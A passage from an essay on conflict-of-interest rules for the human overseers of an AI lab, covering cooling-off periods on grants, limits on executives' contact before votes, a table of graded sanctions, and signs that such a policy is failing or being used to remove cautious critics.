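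Cooling-off periods deal with rewards that arrive after someone leaves. The usual form is a one-year ban on taking a job at the lab, but for overseers who run charities, the ban should also cover grants. In case A, the trustee could resign after a vote that helps the lab and see her charity's grant rise from $3 million to $10 million. The lab could let its fund renew the grant at $3 million but forbid any increase for a year. This would sometimes delay money for good work, which is a reason to keep the period short.

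The policy should also bind the lab's executives. Even an overseer who discloses everything is in a difficult position if a founder calls about a donation the week before a vote. Executives and fund managers should not discuss grants with an overseer while a decision that matters to them is pending. The officer should look into any grant that ends soon after an unwelcome vote.

Severe penalties are not much use if nobody applies them, and federal prosecutors seldom use section 208. A lab's overseers may hesitate just as much to remove a colleague over a missing form. Smaller sanctions are easier to use:

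| Breach | Possible sanction |
|---|---|
| Honest omission with no effect on a decision | Correct the entry within 14 days |
| Repeated late disclosure | A published finding, and no votes until the register is complete |
| Taking part despite a material tie | A new vote without the person, and suspension for six months |
| Deliberate concealment | Removal, or no renewal at the end of the term |

Trustees with one-year terms, such as Anthropic's, can consider a colleague's record when the term ends. The new vote in the third row works better for grants than for releases. A fund can hold its payments for 30 days in case a problem emerges, but a lab that withdraws a model can't undo what people have already done with it. The officer should therefore check for conflicts most carefully just before a release.

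### Signs that a policy is failing

A lab can have all of these rules and still not follow them. Some failures leave traces that an auditor, or a journalist with access to the right records, could find:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The overseer misses the vote but not the discussion | The minutes list abstentions but nobody leaving; the overseer received the papers |
| Waivers become routine | Nearly every request succeeds, the reasons repeat word for word, and there is no sign of a search for a replacement |
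| Overseers disclose only under pressure | Entries in the register date from after a vote or a reporter's call |
| Donors split gifts to stay below a limit | Several gifts from related donors fall just under it |
| An overseer has too many conflicts for the post | The person misses more than, say, a quarter of decisions |
| Someone uses conflict claims to remove critics | Complaints mostly name people who asked for delays, and don't specify a decision the tie affected |

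None of these signs is conclusive. If a lab grants 19 of 20 waiver requests, it may be careless, or its overseers may ask only when they have a strong case. The written reasons would help show which. The timing of a disclosure can mislead too, because a body may have dealt with a tie privately before a reporter asked about it. A dated public register would show whether it had.

The last failure is the most dangerous for a safety body because it uses the policy to defeat the policy's purpose. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed an entire vaccine committee over members' alleged conflicts, which shows that the person who complains may also want control of the seats. A lab can check whether complaints fall mostly on overseers who have opposed releases. Suppose three of its ten overseers have done so, and five of the six conflict complaints in a year name one of those three. If complaints fell on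 overseers at random, the chance of at least five naming one of the three would be about 1%.

Cautious overseers may really have more ties that matter, for example if the same few donors fund most safety research. The officer can test this by checking every overseer for the kind of tie in the complaint. A chief executive might object that a cautious trustee's charity gets 8% of its money from a donor who wants slower development, and the officer might find that a friendlier trustee's charity gets 12% from one of the lab's founders. The lab would then have to apply the same rule to both trustees or explain why it didn't.
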